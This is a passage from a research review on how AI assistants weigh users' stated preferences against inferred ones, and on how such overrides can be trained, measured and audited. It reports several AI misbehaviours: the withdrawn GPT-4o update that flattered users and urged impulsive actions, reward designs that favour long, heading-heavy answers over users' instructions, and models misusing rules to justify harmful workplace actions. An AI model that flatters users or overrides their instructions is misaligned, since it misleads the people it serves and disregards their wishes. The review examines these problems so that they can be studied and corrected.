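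The memory-aware model replaces $R(q,y)$ with $R(q,y,M)$, where $M$ is the user's memories. In practice it compares the two answers on twelve features, which a language model proposed after seeing some of the participants' choices. The probability that the user prefers the answer with memory is

$$p=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_{k=1}^{12}w_k x_k\Big),$$

where $x_k$ is the standardised value of feature $k$, $w_k$ is its learned weight and $b$ is a constant. The largest weights were for having more headings (0.65) and being longer (0.57). The relevance of the memories came next (0.39), followed by whether the evidence justified the answer's assumptions about the user (0.32). Making unwarranted assumptions counted against an answer (−0.20).

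With these weights, adding a few headings to an answer can offset the penalty for unwarranted assumptions. None of the twelve features measures whether an answer follows the user's instructions. An assistant trained on this reward might therefore learn to write long answers with many headings, even for someone who had asked for short ones. The researchers haven't yet trained an assistant on this reward.

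The 72.8% is close to how often people agreed with themselves. When ten participants repeated some of their judgments three days later, they chose the same side in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had felt strongly. But the study can't show how often memory helps in everyday use, because a language model had picked the 15 pairs per person, out of 100, in which memory made the most difference. The study also doesn't separate stated preferences from inferred ones. ChatGPT was instructed to blend its inferences into the memories when it built the profiles, so "most productive at noon" could be something the user said or a guess.

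### Choosing among models for a known user

A study of routers, which choose among several models' answers, is more favourable to personalisation. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated how much people's tastes differ from 115,396 votes on Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers. They then simulated users with those tastes and predicted how often each would prefer a strategy's answer to one from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in their set:

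| Strategy | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| Pick the best of ten models' answers for an average user | 54% |
| Pick the best of ten for this user | 65% |
| The same, with her tastes learned from 40 choices | 60% |
| Tell Gemini 2.5 Pro her tastes in the prompt | 68% |
| Pick from six models' answers, with and without such instructions | 77% |

The test of these strategies used simulated users whose preferences match the estimated model exactly and never change, so a router that knows those preferences can't misjudge them. The 87 participants in the other study judged real answers based on memories that might not be relevant. The two studies are compatible if knowing that someone likes tables and short paragraphs improves an answer, but working nine facts about her life into it does not.

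The researchers wrote the instructions in the prompt from the estimated tastes, using at most four per user, so the instructions were not really stated preferences either. Links supplied 42% of the benefit over a fresh answer without instructions, and the model scores an answer higher for a link even if the link is broken. If links were worth nothing, instructions would win 61% of the time and routing 64%. Still, the result suggests a user who writes a few accurate sentences about her tastes could gain about as much as from a system that infers them.

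Fradkin and colleagues also give a formula for combining a lasting taste with the current request. User $i$'s taste for a feature such as length, on prompt $p$, is

$$\beta_{ip}=\beta_0+Bh_p+\nu_i,$$

where $\beta_0$ is the average taste, $Bh_p$ is the shift that the prompt causes and $\nu_i$ is her lasting difference from other people. Because the terms simply add up, a strong enough habit of choosing long answers can outweigh a request for a short one. This is the problem with recommender systems that treat a dislike as one more term in a weighted sum.

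### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Approval is easier to collect than careful comparisons, because users give it as they chat. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it then used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Say the main signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.3 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the main signal has $1-w$, flattery earns more when

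$$0.6w>0.2(1-w),\quad\text{or}\quad w>0.25.$$

The main signal still favours the candid answer and has up to three times the weight, but it doesn't decide the outcome because it rates the two answers more similarly.

OpenAI released the model after the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. In its first statement, quoted on the company's forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

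A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer when she read it, but if ChatGPT encouraged her to resign, she may feel differently after she does. In effect, training on many such ratings made agreement the inferred preference, and the resulting model could apply it even to someone who had asked for blunt criticism. OpenAI's assessment is early, though, and doesn't name the ratings as the only cause. OpenAI also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

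### Training on written rules

Instead of rewarding a model for winning approval, developers can reward it for following written principles. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), a model drafts an answer, criticises it against a list of principles and revises it. Each training prompt comes with a randomly chosen list, so the model has to learn to apply whatever principles it receives. A company using this method could change its rule on overrides without retraining the model.

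Another method trains the model on documents about its rules before training it on examples of them. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents that gave different explanations for the same taste in cheese. The first copy's documents attributed it to a liking for affordable things, and the second's to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical examples, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

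The same ambiguity affects ordinary training data for assistants. When a user with an English setting writes in English and gets an English answer, the example fits both "obey the setting" and "follow the best guess". Adding more such examples wouldn't teach a model what to do when the two conflict.

Explaining the reasons for a rule can also help. Li and colleagues tested models on harmful workplace actions, and 20% of one model's responses misused the rules to justify the harm. Adding explanations cut this to 2%, while adding more detailed rules cut it to 12%.

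But a few contrary examples can undo the effect of what a model has read. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose ships for trading voyages, either by following a charter or by maximising profit. After reading about the charter and then training on examples that fitted both the charter and profit, one model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 examples to favour profit, the rate fell to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before, so asking an assistant whether it respects users' settings is a poor way to find out.

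Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven rules out of the later examples. The model followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that in early experiments, the effects of such reading tended to disappear after reasoning training and didn't carry over to realistic tests of chat and agents. A company that wants settings to prevail therefore needs to include examples in which the model follows a setting against its best guess.

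### Training models to ask

Models often ask the wrong questions unless they are trained to ask better ones. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tests whether a model can tell which object a user means. By default, the model asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none and failed to ask one in 73.9% of the ambiguous cases. Most of the questions offered further help, such as adding an item to the cart.

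Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, reward a model separately for asking well and for asking at the right time. The first reward is proportional to how much the user's reply helps a fixed copy of the model predict the correct answer $y^*$:

$$\log P(y^*\mid\text{with the reply})-\log P(y^*\mid\text{without the reply}).$$

A reply that raises the probability from 20% to 80% scores $\log 4$, or about 1.39, while a vague question that gets an uninformative reply scores close to zero.

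The second reward is +0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and −0.3 for failing to. On a clear request, it is −0.3 for asking and 0 for simply answering. If a request has probability $r$ of being ambiguous, asking has the higher expected reward when

$$0.3r-0.3(1-r)>-0.3r,\quad\text{or}\quad r>\tfrac13.$$

So this bonus by itself sets a threshold for asking, whether or not its designer thinks of it as one.

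On questions about financial reports, the trained model asked a clarifying question for 87.3% of ambiguous requests and 26.0% of clear ones. A model trained only on example conversations never asked, and one prompted to decide for itself whether to ask did so more often for clear requests than for ambiguous ones. But only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests, the trained model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about three in five of its questions would be unnecessary.

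In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed some details from image descriptions and trained an assistant to recover them by questioning a simulated user who knew the full description. The reward was the share of missing details that the assistant recovered. In a study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant helped people match a reference image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time.

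This teaches a model to fill gaps in a user's stated preferences. To teach it when to override them, a designer could instead hide from the model whether the user still wants what her setting says. The simulated user should also sometimes be unsure, because real people haven't always decided what they want. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) adds that the same request can be ambiguous from one user and clear from another, so the reward for asking should depend on what the assistant already knows about the user.

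### What people want when a preference is in doubt

Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, come closest to a training set for these conflicts. They showed annotators 500 conversations in five languages. In each, a user's earlier preference was uncontradicted, in doubt or replaced by newer evidence. These are the shares of annotators' choices that went to each kind of reply:

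| Reply | Uncontradicted | In doubt | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the earlier preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Ask for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Check whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offer options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Change course | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

Almost nobody wanted the assistant to ask a question when nothing contradicted the preference. Even when newer evidence had replaced the preference, only about a quarter of choices favored changing course without asking, while 45% favored one of the two kinds of question. This supports asking before overriding a preference, at least in conversation, where a question is easy to answer.

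Eight models replied acceptably 83% of the time when nothing contradicted the stated preference, but only 37% when it was in doubt and 48% when it had been replaced. They were much better at picking a suitable reply from a list than at writing one. Prompts mostly made them more cautious in every situation, even when caution wasn't needed.

Training worked better. Across four smaller models, standard reinforcement learning raised the share of acceptable replies from 48.0% to 55.5%. Dey and colleagues then added a reward based on the model's internal activity as it began to reply. A probe used this activity to predict the kind of reply, and the reward was higher when the prediction matched the annotators' choices for the situation. Adding this reward raised the share to 65.5%.

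### A matched training set

A training set for overrides should keep the user's statement fixed and change one piece of context at a time, so that a model can't succeed by always obeying, always personalising or always asking. The cases below are illustrative:

| Statement | The statement should win | The inference should win | The assistant should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer in English" | She is on hotel wifi in Berlin | She wants a reply to a letter from her German landlord | She has translated every answer into German for a month |
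| "Plan my meals around marathon training" | The race is in three weeks | She ran the race on Sunday | She has hurt her knee and may not run |
| "Keep answers short" | She asks how much fuel her generator holds | She asks whether she can run it in the garage, so the answer needs a warning | She has asked for more detail after each of the last ten answers |

The set should also include cases where the same memory should influence some responses more than others. *MemAdapter* (Ning, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who is a cardiologist. An assistant can use more technical language when it explains a new guideline to her, but her profession shouldn't make it recommend the treatment she favours when the patient's results support another.

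Each case needs a label for every preference, like the apply-or-suppress labels in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, and a record of whether the user stated the preference or the system inferred it. It also needs good and bad answers to compare, and Dey and colleagues supply two of each for every turn. Some pairs of cases should differ only in whether a preference is recorded as stated or inferred. People should label at least some cases drawn from their own settings and histories, for the same reason that the 87 participants judged their own memories.

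A training set with equal numbers of cases where the stated preference is right and where it is wrong would be easy to learn from, but would overstate how often statements are out of date. If the statement is wrong in half of the training cases, a signal with a likelihood ratio of 10 makes the inference 91% likely to be right, compared with 34% at the 5% base rate used earlier. A model that learned the first figure would override far too often. The designer can correct for this by giving 19 times as much weight to cases where the statement is right as to cases where it is wrong.

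The rewards should also reflect how much harm each mistake causes. If the illustrative losses given earlier were used as penalties, a model that estimated the probabilities correctly and maximised its average score would learn the matching thresholds for asking and overriding, without anyone writing them into a prompt.

To find out whether the model has learned the principle, the designer should leave whole kinds of conflict out of training and test on those. If the training cases cover language and diet, for example, the test could cover travel bookings. Subtracting a fixed bias when the model answers, as in the over-personalization study, could correct some of the remaining errors.

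Software can enforce part of the ordering without any training. *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an assistant in which the current request takes precedence over stored preferences, and explicit preferences take precedence over inferred ones. Once a user rejects a preference, the system can't add it again automatically. This would stop an assistant from repeatedly concluding that the traveller wants German after she has said no. But the model still has to learn to recognise when a race is over or a landlord's letter needs a German reply, because a fixed order isn't enough to identify those cases.

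## Auditing overrides

A company that trains an assistant on carefully matched cases may still not know how often the assistant overrides real users' preferences. To find out, an auditor has to decide what to count and then work out what the users wanted.

### Four measures

The first two measures below cover conflicts, meaning cases where a stated preference applies but the assistant's inference contradicts it. The other two cover what happens after an override.

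| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Wrongful override rate | Overrides of statements that users still stood by, as a share of all conflicts where they still stood by the statement |
| Missed override rate | Times the assistant obeyed a statement that no longer reflected what the user wanted, as a share of all conflicts where the statement was out of date |
| Disclosure rate | Overrides that the assistant told the user about, as a share of all overrides |
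| Persistence of corrections | Corrections still in effect after a set time, such as 30 days, as a share of all corrections the user hasn't withdrawn |

The first two rates mean little separately. An assistant that never overrides anything has a perfect wrongful override rate, and one that always overrides has a perfect missed override rate. Suppose there are 1,000 conflicts, and the statement is out of date in 50 of them. One assistant always obeys, and another sometimes overrides:

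| | Wrongful overrides | Missed overrides | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 0 of 950 (0%) | 50 of 50 (100%) | 50 |
| Sometimes overrides | 19 of 950 (2%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 191 |

The last column uses the earlier illustrative losses of 9 for a wrongful override and 1 for a missed one. The second assistant does almost four times as much harm, even though its percentages look much better, because most of the statements are still accurate. It would do better than simple obedience only if it made at most three wrongful overrides, or about 0.3%. An auditor should therefore report the number of cases behind each rate.

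An assistant could also score zero on both rates by asking a question in every conflict, so the auditor should count questions too.

### A paired test

To test whether location overrides a language setting, an auditor can set an assistant to English, ask where to buy a rain jacket, and change only the user's location from New York to Berlin. The auditor should decide beforehand which parts of the answer should change, in this case the shops and prices but not the language. The same method works for device and history. Like the matched training set, the test needs requests where context should change the language, such as a request to draft a reply to a German landlord.

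A single pair of answers proves little, since a model can answer the same request differently each time. Suppose the auditor runs each version 300 times and gets 3 German answers in New York and 15 in Berlin. The rates are 1% and 5%, and the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.01\times 0.99}{300}+\frac{0.05\times 0.95}{300}}\approx 0.014.$$

The 95% confidence interval for the effect of location runs from about 1.3 to 6.7 percentage points. Location matters, but a few of the 15 German answers would probably have appeared anyway.

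Even if all 300 Berlin answers were in English, the true rate of German answers could still be about 1%, since $0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$. After $n$ trials without an override, the upper 95% limit on the rate is roughly $3/n$. Showing that the second assistant had reached a wrongful override rate of 0.3% would take about 950 trials without a wrongful override.

These limits assume that the trials are independent. Thirty requests run ten times each produce 300 answers, but if the assistant always handles a given request the same way, they amount to only 30 trials. The upper limit is then almost 10%.

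Many effects of context aren't as easy to classify as the language of an answer. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, measured how location changes the websites that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. They sent every request twice under identical conditions and calculated how much the two lists of sources overlapped (shared sources divided by all the different sources in either list). They then subtracted the overlap between answers for different places:

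$$\text{effect of location}=\text{overlap}_{\text{same place}}-\text{overlap}_{\text{different places}}.$$

An effect of zero means that changing the location altered the sources no more than repeating the request did. The study used 300 questions and 31,200 answers. These are the effects of moving the user to another country, either by declaring a location to the model or by connecting from a different network:

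| What changed | "Near me" questions | Other questions that depend on place | Questions that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, declared location | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT, network | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemini, network | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

Declared locations did not affect Gemini's answers. An auditor who only switched VPN servers would have concluded that location does not affect ChatGPT's answers, and one who only changed the declared location would have concluded the same about Gemini. The 0.23 change is the most suspicious result because it comes from questions such as which robot vacuum is best. Some of that change may still help users, since shops in different countries sell different vacuums.

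When ChatGPT answered "near me" questions for two different places, the answers shared only 4% of the businesses and products they recommended. But two answers to an identical request shared only 23%, so much of the difference would have appeared without changing the place. Chen and Koudas also repeated one set of requests three days later from the same connection and found changes of at most 0.05, so time doesn't explain Gemini's results. They tested small models through the companies' developer interfaces, which may behave differently from the apps.

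A placebo can show whether a model is responding to the location itself or just to the presence of a line about location. Col and Chan used the word "Unknown" as the location in the system prompt. Llama was about 56 times as likely to mention the supposed location with this placebo as with no location line, and naming a real country increased the rate by a further factor of about ten.

An auditor can test how a memory affects an assistant's answers by removing that memory and changing nothing else. *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2026) uses this test to decide whether an assistant should keep a memory. In the paper's example, a user asks for a restaurant that suits a vegetarian colleague, and the assistant records that the user is vegetarian. ConMem generates three future requests: one where the memory should help, one where it should make no difference, and one where changed circumstances could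 make it harmful. It then compares the answers with and without the memory. Comparing answers to a request for a birthday steakhouse, for example, would reveal that the assistant had recorded the colleague's diet as the user's.

### OpenAI's test of users' names

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large paired test that OpenAI ran on six of its models. The researchers gave the models the opening messages of real chats and changed only the user's name, which was supplied through ChatGPT's memory or custom instructions. GPT-4o then judged whether the difference between two answers reflected a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor.

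Some such pairs arise by chance. If a model suggests nursing to everyone half the time and medicine the other half, a quarter of the pairs will have nursing for Mary and medicine for John, and another quarter will have the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, which gives zero in this example.

The researchers also had to withhold from GPT-4o which answer went to whom. With that information, it labeled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the names. An auditor who uses a model to judge overrides should likewise withhold which answer came from Berlin.

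For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% in random chats for every model. It was highest in open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% when writing stories, while the others stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant difference in answer quality. Human raters largely agreed with GPT-4o about gender (a correlation of 0.86) but less so about race, where the correlation fell to 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and white names.

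With GPT-4o mini, stereotypes were about twice as common across tasks when the user's name came from memory as when it came from custom instructions. This matters for auditing stated and inferred preferences because the same fact can have a different effect depending on how it reaches the model, so auditing one route can't replace auditing the other.

A first name also leaves out much of what reveals who someone is, such as how they write. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares names with dialect, earlier chats and explicit labels. Its 14.8 million prompts asked three models, including GPT-5.2, for advice on health, salaries and the law. The kind of cue mattered more than the group it pointed to. Changes in the answers correlated at about 0.98 between Black and white users when the kind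 of cue was the same, but at only 0.66 within one group when the cues differed.

Names and earlier chats produced little average difference between the groups. Dialect and explicit labels often produced differences, sometimes in opposite directions, so a test based only on names could have missed them. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) similarly found that conclusions depend on the cue, and suggests that explicit labels may exaggerate how much a model personalises in ordinary use. An auditor testing the effect of location could signal it through a profile field, a network address and a passing mention of a hotel in Berlin.

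These studies measure whether a signal such as a user's name or dialect influences answers when it shouldn't. None of the users had stated a preference that the signal contradicted, so an audit of overrides has to add one.

### Planting changes in a user's history

*Why Bother Me Again?* tests whether assistants adapt when preferences change. It follows four simulated users, based on renamed characters from two American sitcoms, through 99 sessions each. Each user has 28 preferences, 14 for work and 14 for private life, on matters such as how much the assistant should explain and whether it may act without approval. The users don't name these preferences, but react when the assistant gets them wrong.

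For each user, five scripted events change one preference each, which makes 20 changes among 112 preferences. For example, an assistant might send a message too early, after which the user wants to approve such messages first. The researchers tested each of the 20 preferences before its event and again after the last session. They ran every test three times from a saved copy of the assistant's memory, so that one test couldn't affect another. The table gives averages for four models:

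| What the assistant had | Correct across all 112 preferences at the end | Correct both before and after a change |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 49.6% | 11.2% |
| Raw messages, retrieved by similarity | 49.9% | 15.0% |
| Mem0, a memory system | 50.0% | 14.2% |
| MemOS, another memory system | 50.0% | 10.8% |
| Notes in a file that the model reads in full | 59.2% | 25.4% |
| The current preference, supplied by the researchers | 99.0% | 98.3% |

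Choosing at random would get about 45% in the first column. The second column requires two correct answers, one before and one after each preference change, for the same reason that an audit needs both error rates. An assistant that never updated would score zero because it would be wrong after every change, as would one that always assumed the new preference, because it would be wrong before every change.

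The near-perfect scores in the last row show that the models could follow a preference once they had it, but they usually didn't have it. In a sample of tests, the three retrieval systems gave the model a usable preference in 7 of 334 cases, compared with 60 of 111 for the file. But the file also caused preferences to spread between work and private life. Where preferences for the two differed, the models got both right 14.4% of the time with the file and 21.8% with no memory.

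With only twenty changes, the differences among the retrieval systems could easily be luck. The file's advantage is more convincing because it appeared with all four models. But since the users never wrote their preferences down, the benchmark tests how assistants revise their own inferences. A version for overrides would start with a standing instruction and then introduce an event that removes the reason for it.

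### Test accounts and donated data

Outside auditors also need to test the products people use, because a model can behave differently in them. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), Wang, Ho and Koyejo had 800 people paste the same 13 prompts into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When the prompt asked for company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93% of answers from models with no user history and 35% from real accounts. Those models are now old, but *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports a similar gap for benchmark scores.

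Test accounts let an auditor change one signal on a live service. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024. AI agents played 14 characters, each with many accounts that behaved alike but differed in the age, gender or location they showed X. Averaged over all the characters, changing these signals had almost no effect. For individual characters, the same change could increase or reduce how much of a type of content X showed them, and significant effects were about twice as common as expected by chance. An audit that reports one average could miss a group whose preferences the service often overrides.

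EU users have a legal right to a copy of their personal data, which they can donate to researchers who want to study what happened to real people. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 80 people this way for *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* and found 2,050 saved memories. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without a detectable request from the user, and 84% were directly grounded in what the user had said. The researchers detected requests by looking for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", so they may have missed requests that were worded differently. Still, most of these memories are clearly not standing instructions, and an assistant that treated them as such would give its own notes the same authority as the user's words.

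Larger collections of conversations can show what memory systems tend to keep. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined about 180,000 ChatGPT conversations from more than a thousand people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. It found that memory disproportionately kept sensitive diagnostic information.

Auditors can use test accounts to establish that a signal changed the assistant's answer, but they have to invent what the accounts' users want. Donated histories come from people with real preferences, but they don't show how the assistant would have answered without the signal, or why it answered as it did.

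### What a company should log

A company can record the reason when the override happens. An illustrative entry for the traveller might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | English, which she chose in the settings on 3 March |
| Signal | Hotel wifi in Berlin |
| Inference | She wants German, with a probability of 5% |
| Action | Answered in German |
| Reason | A rule that matches language to location |
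| Disclosed | No |
| What she did next | Asked for English |

An auditor can see from this entry that the assistant acted far below any reasonable threshold, and can tell which rule to fix. With enough entries, the auditor can calculate the disclosure rate and check whether corrections last.

The most worrying overrides may be missing from the log. When GPT-4o mini answered English questions in German because of one line about Switzerland, no part of the system had detected a conflict, so there would have been nothing to record. The log may also show an action that the model didn't carry out. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, models sometimes selected the right setting and then didn't follow it. For five settings, including short answers and hidden reasoning, only 60% of answers were satisfactory after a correct selection, compared with 95% for the other settings. An auditor should therefore also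 compare a random sample of ordinary answers with the users' settings. It is better for the software to record which rule or memory it used than for the model to write the reason, which may be plausible but not the actual cause.

Logs also create a privacy problem, because they collect a user's locations and habits in one place. A company can reduce the risk by deleting entries after a few months and by giving auditors totals instead of individual entries when totals are enough.

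### Audits and data access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit at least once a year and to share data with regulators and approved researchers, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission*. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT counts as a very large online search engine and has until January 2027 to comply with these duties (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026) reports that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot in this category.

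It is unclear whether the duties cover ordinary conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. The Commission similarly designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging service. But OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which could include the chat function. If the traveller's assistant searches the web for jackets, the duties probably cover its answer, but they might not cover a letter it drafts without searching.

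Approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, such as harm to minors, mental well-being or elections, and to check whether a company's remedies are adequate. They could plausibly request the error rates of ChatGPT's age prediction on those grounds. Someone studying answers in the wrong language would find it harder to show a systemic risk. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right only to data publicly accessible on the service, which excludes private conversations. The annual audit checks whether a company meets its duties under the DSA, which don't include counting overrides. An auditor could therefore find OpenAI fully compliant without calculating any of the four measures.

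### Showing users what a system has inferred

Users can find some mistakes themselves if they can see what the system has recorded about them. ChatGPT lets people review, change and delete its saved memories. Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool that acts before a memory is created. It predicts what a memory system might infer from a message, warns the user if the inference is sensitive, and suggests another wording. More than 94% of the reworded messages prevented the inference while keeping most of the original meaning.

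A list of memories doesn't show what the assistant does with them. A user who sees "Is staying in Berlin" may not realize that it has changed the language of her answers. A more useful display would mark each item as stated or inferred, link to its source conversation, and list the recent answers that used it. It could also let her see an answer without a particular memory, a comparison that ConMem makes automatically. The display should also include signals such as her network address, which can affect answers without becoming a memory.

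### Finding out what the user wanted

The hardest part of an audit is that nobody can tell whether an override was wrongful without knowing what the user wanted. The log shows that the traveller asked for English afterwards, but many users would say nothing. Someone who treats her setting as an instruction could count the German answer as a violation regardless, provided that the setting still applied. Anyone who treats it as evidence needs to know more. Researchers avoid the problem in simulations by deciding what the users want, but with real people there are three common sources of evidence:

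| Source | Can it reveal missed overrides? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking later | Yes | Few people answer, and the assistant's choice may have changed what they want |
| Appeals | Rarely | Only people who notice, object and have a way to appeal will do so |
| Reversals | Sometimes, if the user changes an old setting | The control may be hard to find, or the user may have changed her mind |

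Asking users later gives the most direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues used 1,079 memories that users had reviewed, and the users didn't want the assistant to keep 300 of them (27.8%). ConMem predicted these decisions with 75% accuracy, barely better than the 72% for a rule that keeps every memory, which is another reason not to rely on one overall rate. When decisions to keep and to reject memories count equally, ConMem scores 64% and the rule scores 50%.

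Some groups are more likely to appeal than others. A teenager whom ChatGPT mistakes for an adult, for example, has little reason to. Reversals are more common than appeals, but their number depends on how easy they are to make. Mozilla's one-click button drew more than twice as much feedback from YouTube viewers.

A survey can estimate how many unwanted overrides users leave in place. Suppose users reverse 2% of a company's overrides. The company asks about 500 randomly chosen overrides and learns that 50 were unwanted and that users had reversed 10 of those. The true rate of unwanted overrides is then about 10%, five times the reversal rate. The company could keep multiplying its weekly reversals by five to estimate unwanted overrides, but with only 50 unwanted cases in the survey, the right multiplier could be anywhere from about 3 to 11. It would also have to repeat the survey whenever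 it moved the undo button, since that could change how often users reverse unwanted overrides.

A company could also ask a small random sample of users what they want before the assistant acts. In, say, one of every 200 conflicts between stated and inferred preferences, the assistant would privately record whether it would have obeyed or overridden the user, then ask her which preference to follow. Her answer would come before the assistant's choice could influence it. The company could then estimate the rates of wrongful and missed overrides without overriding anyone in the sample, though some users would still answer carelessly and a few would be asked unnecessarily.
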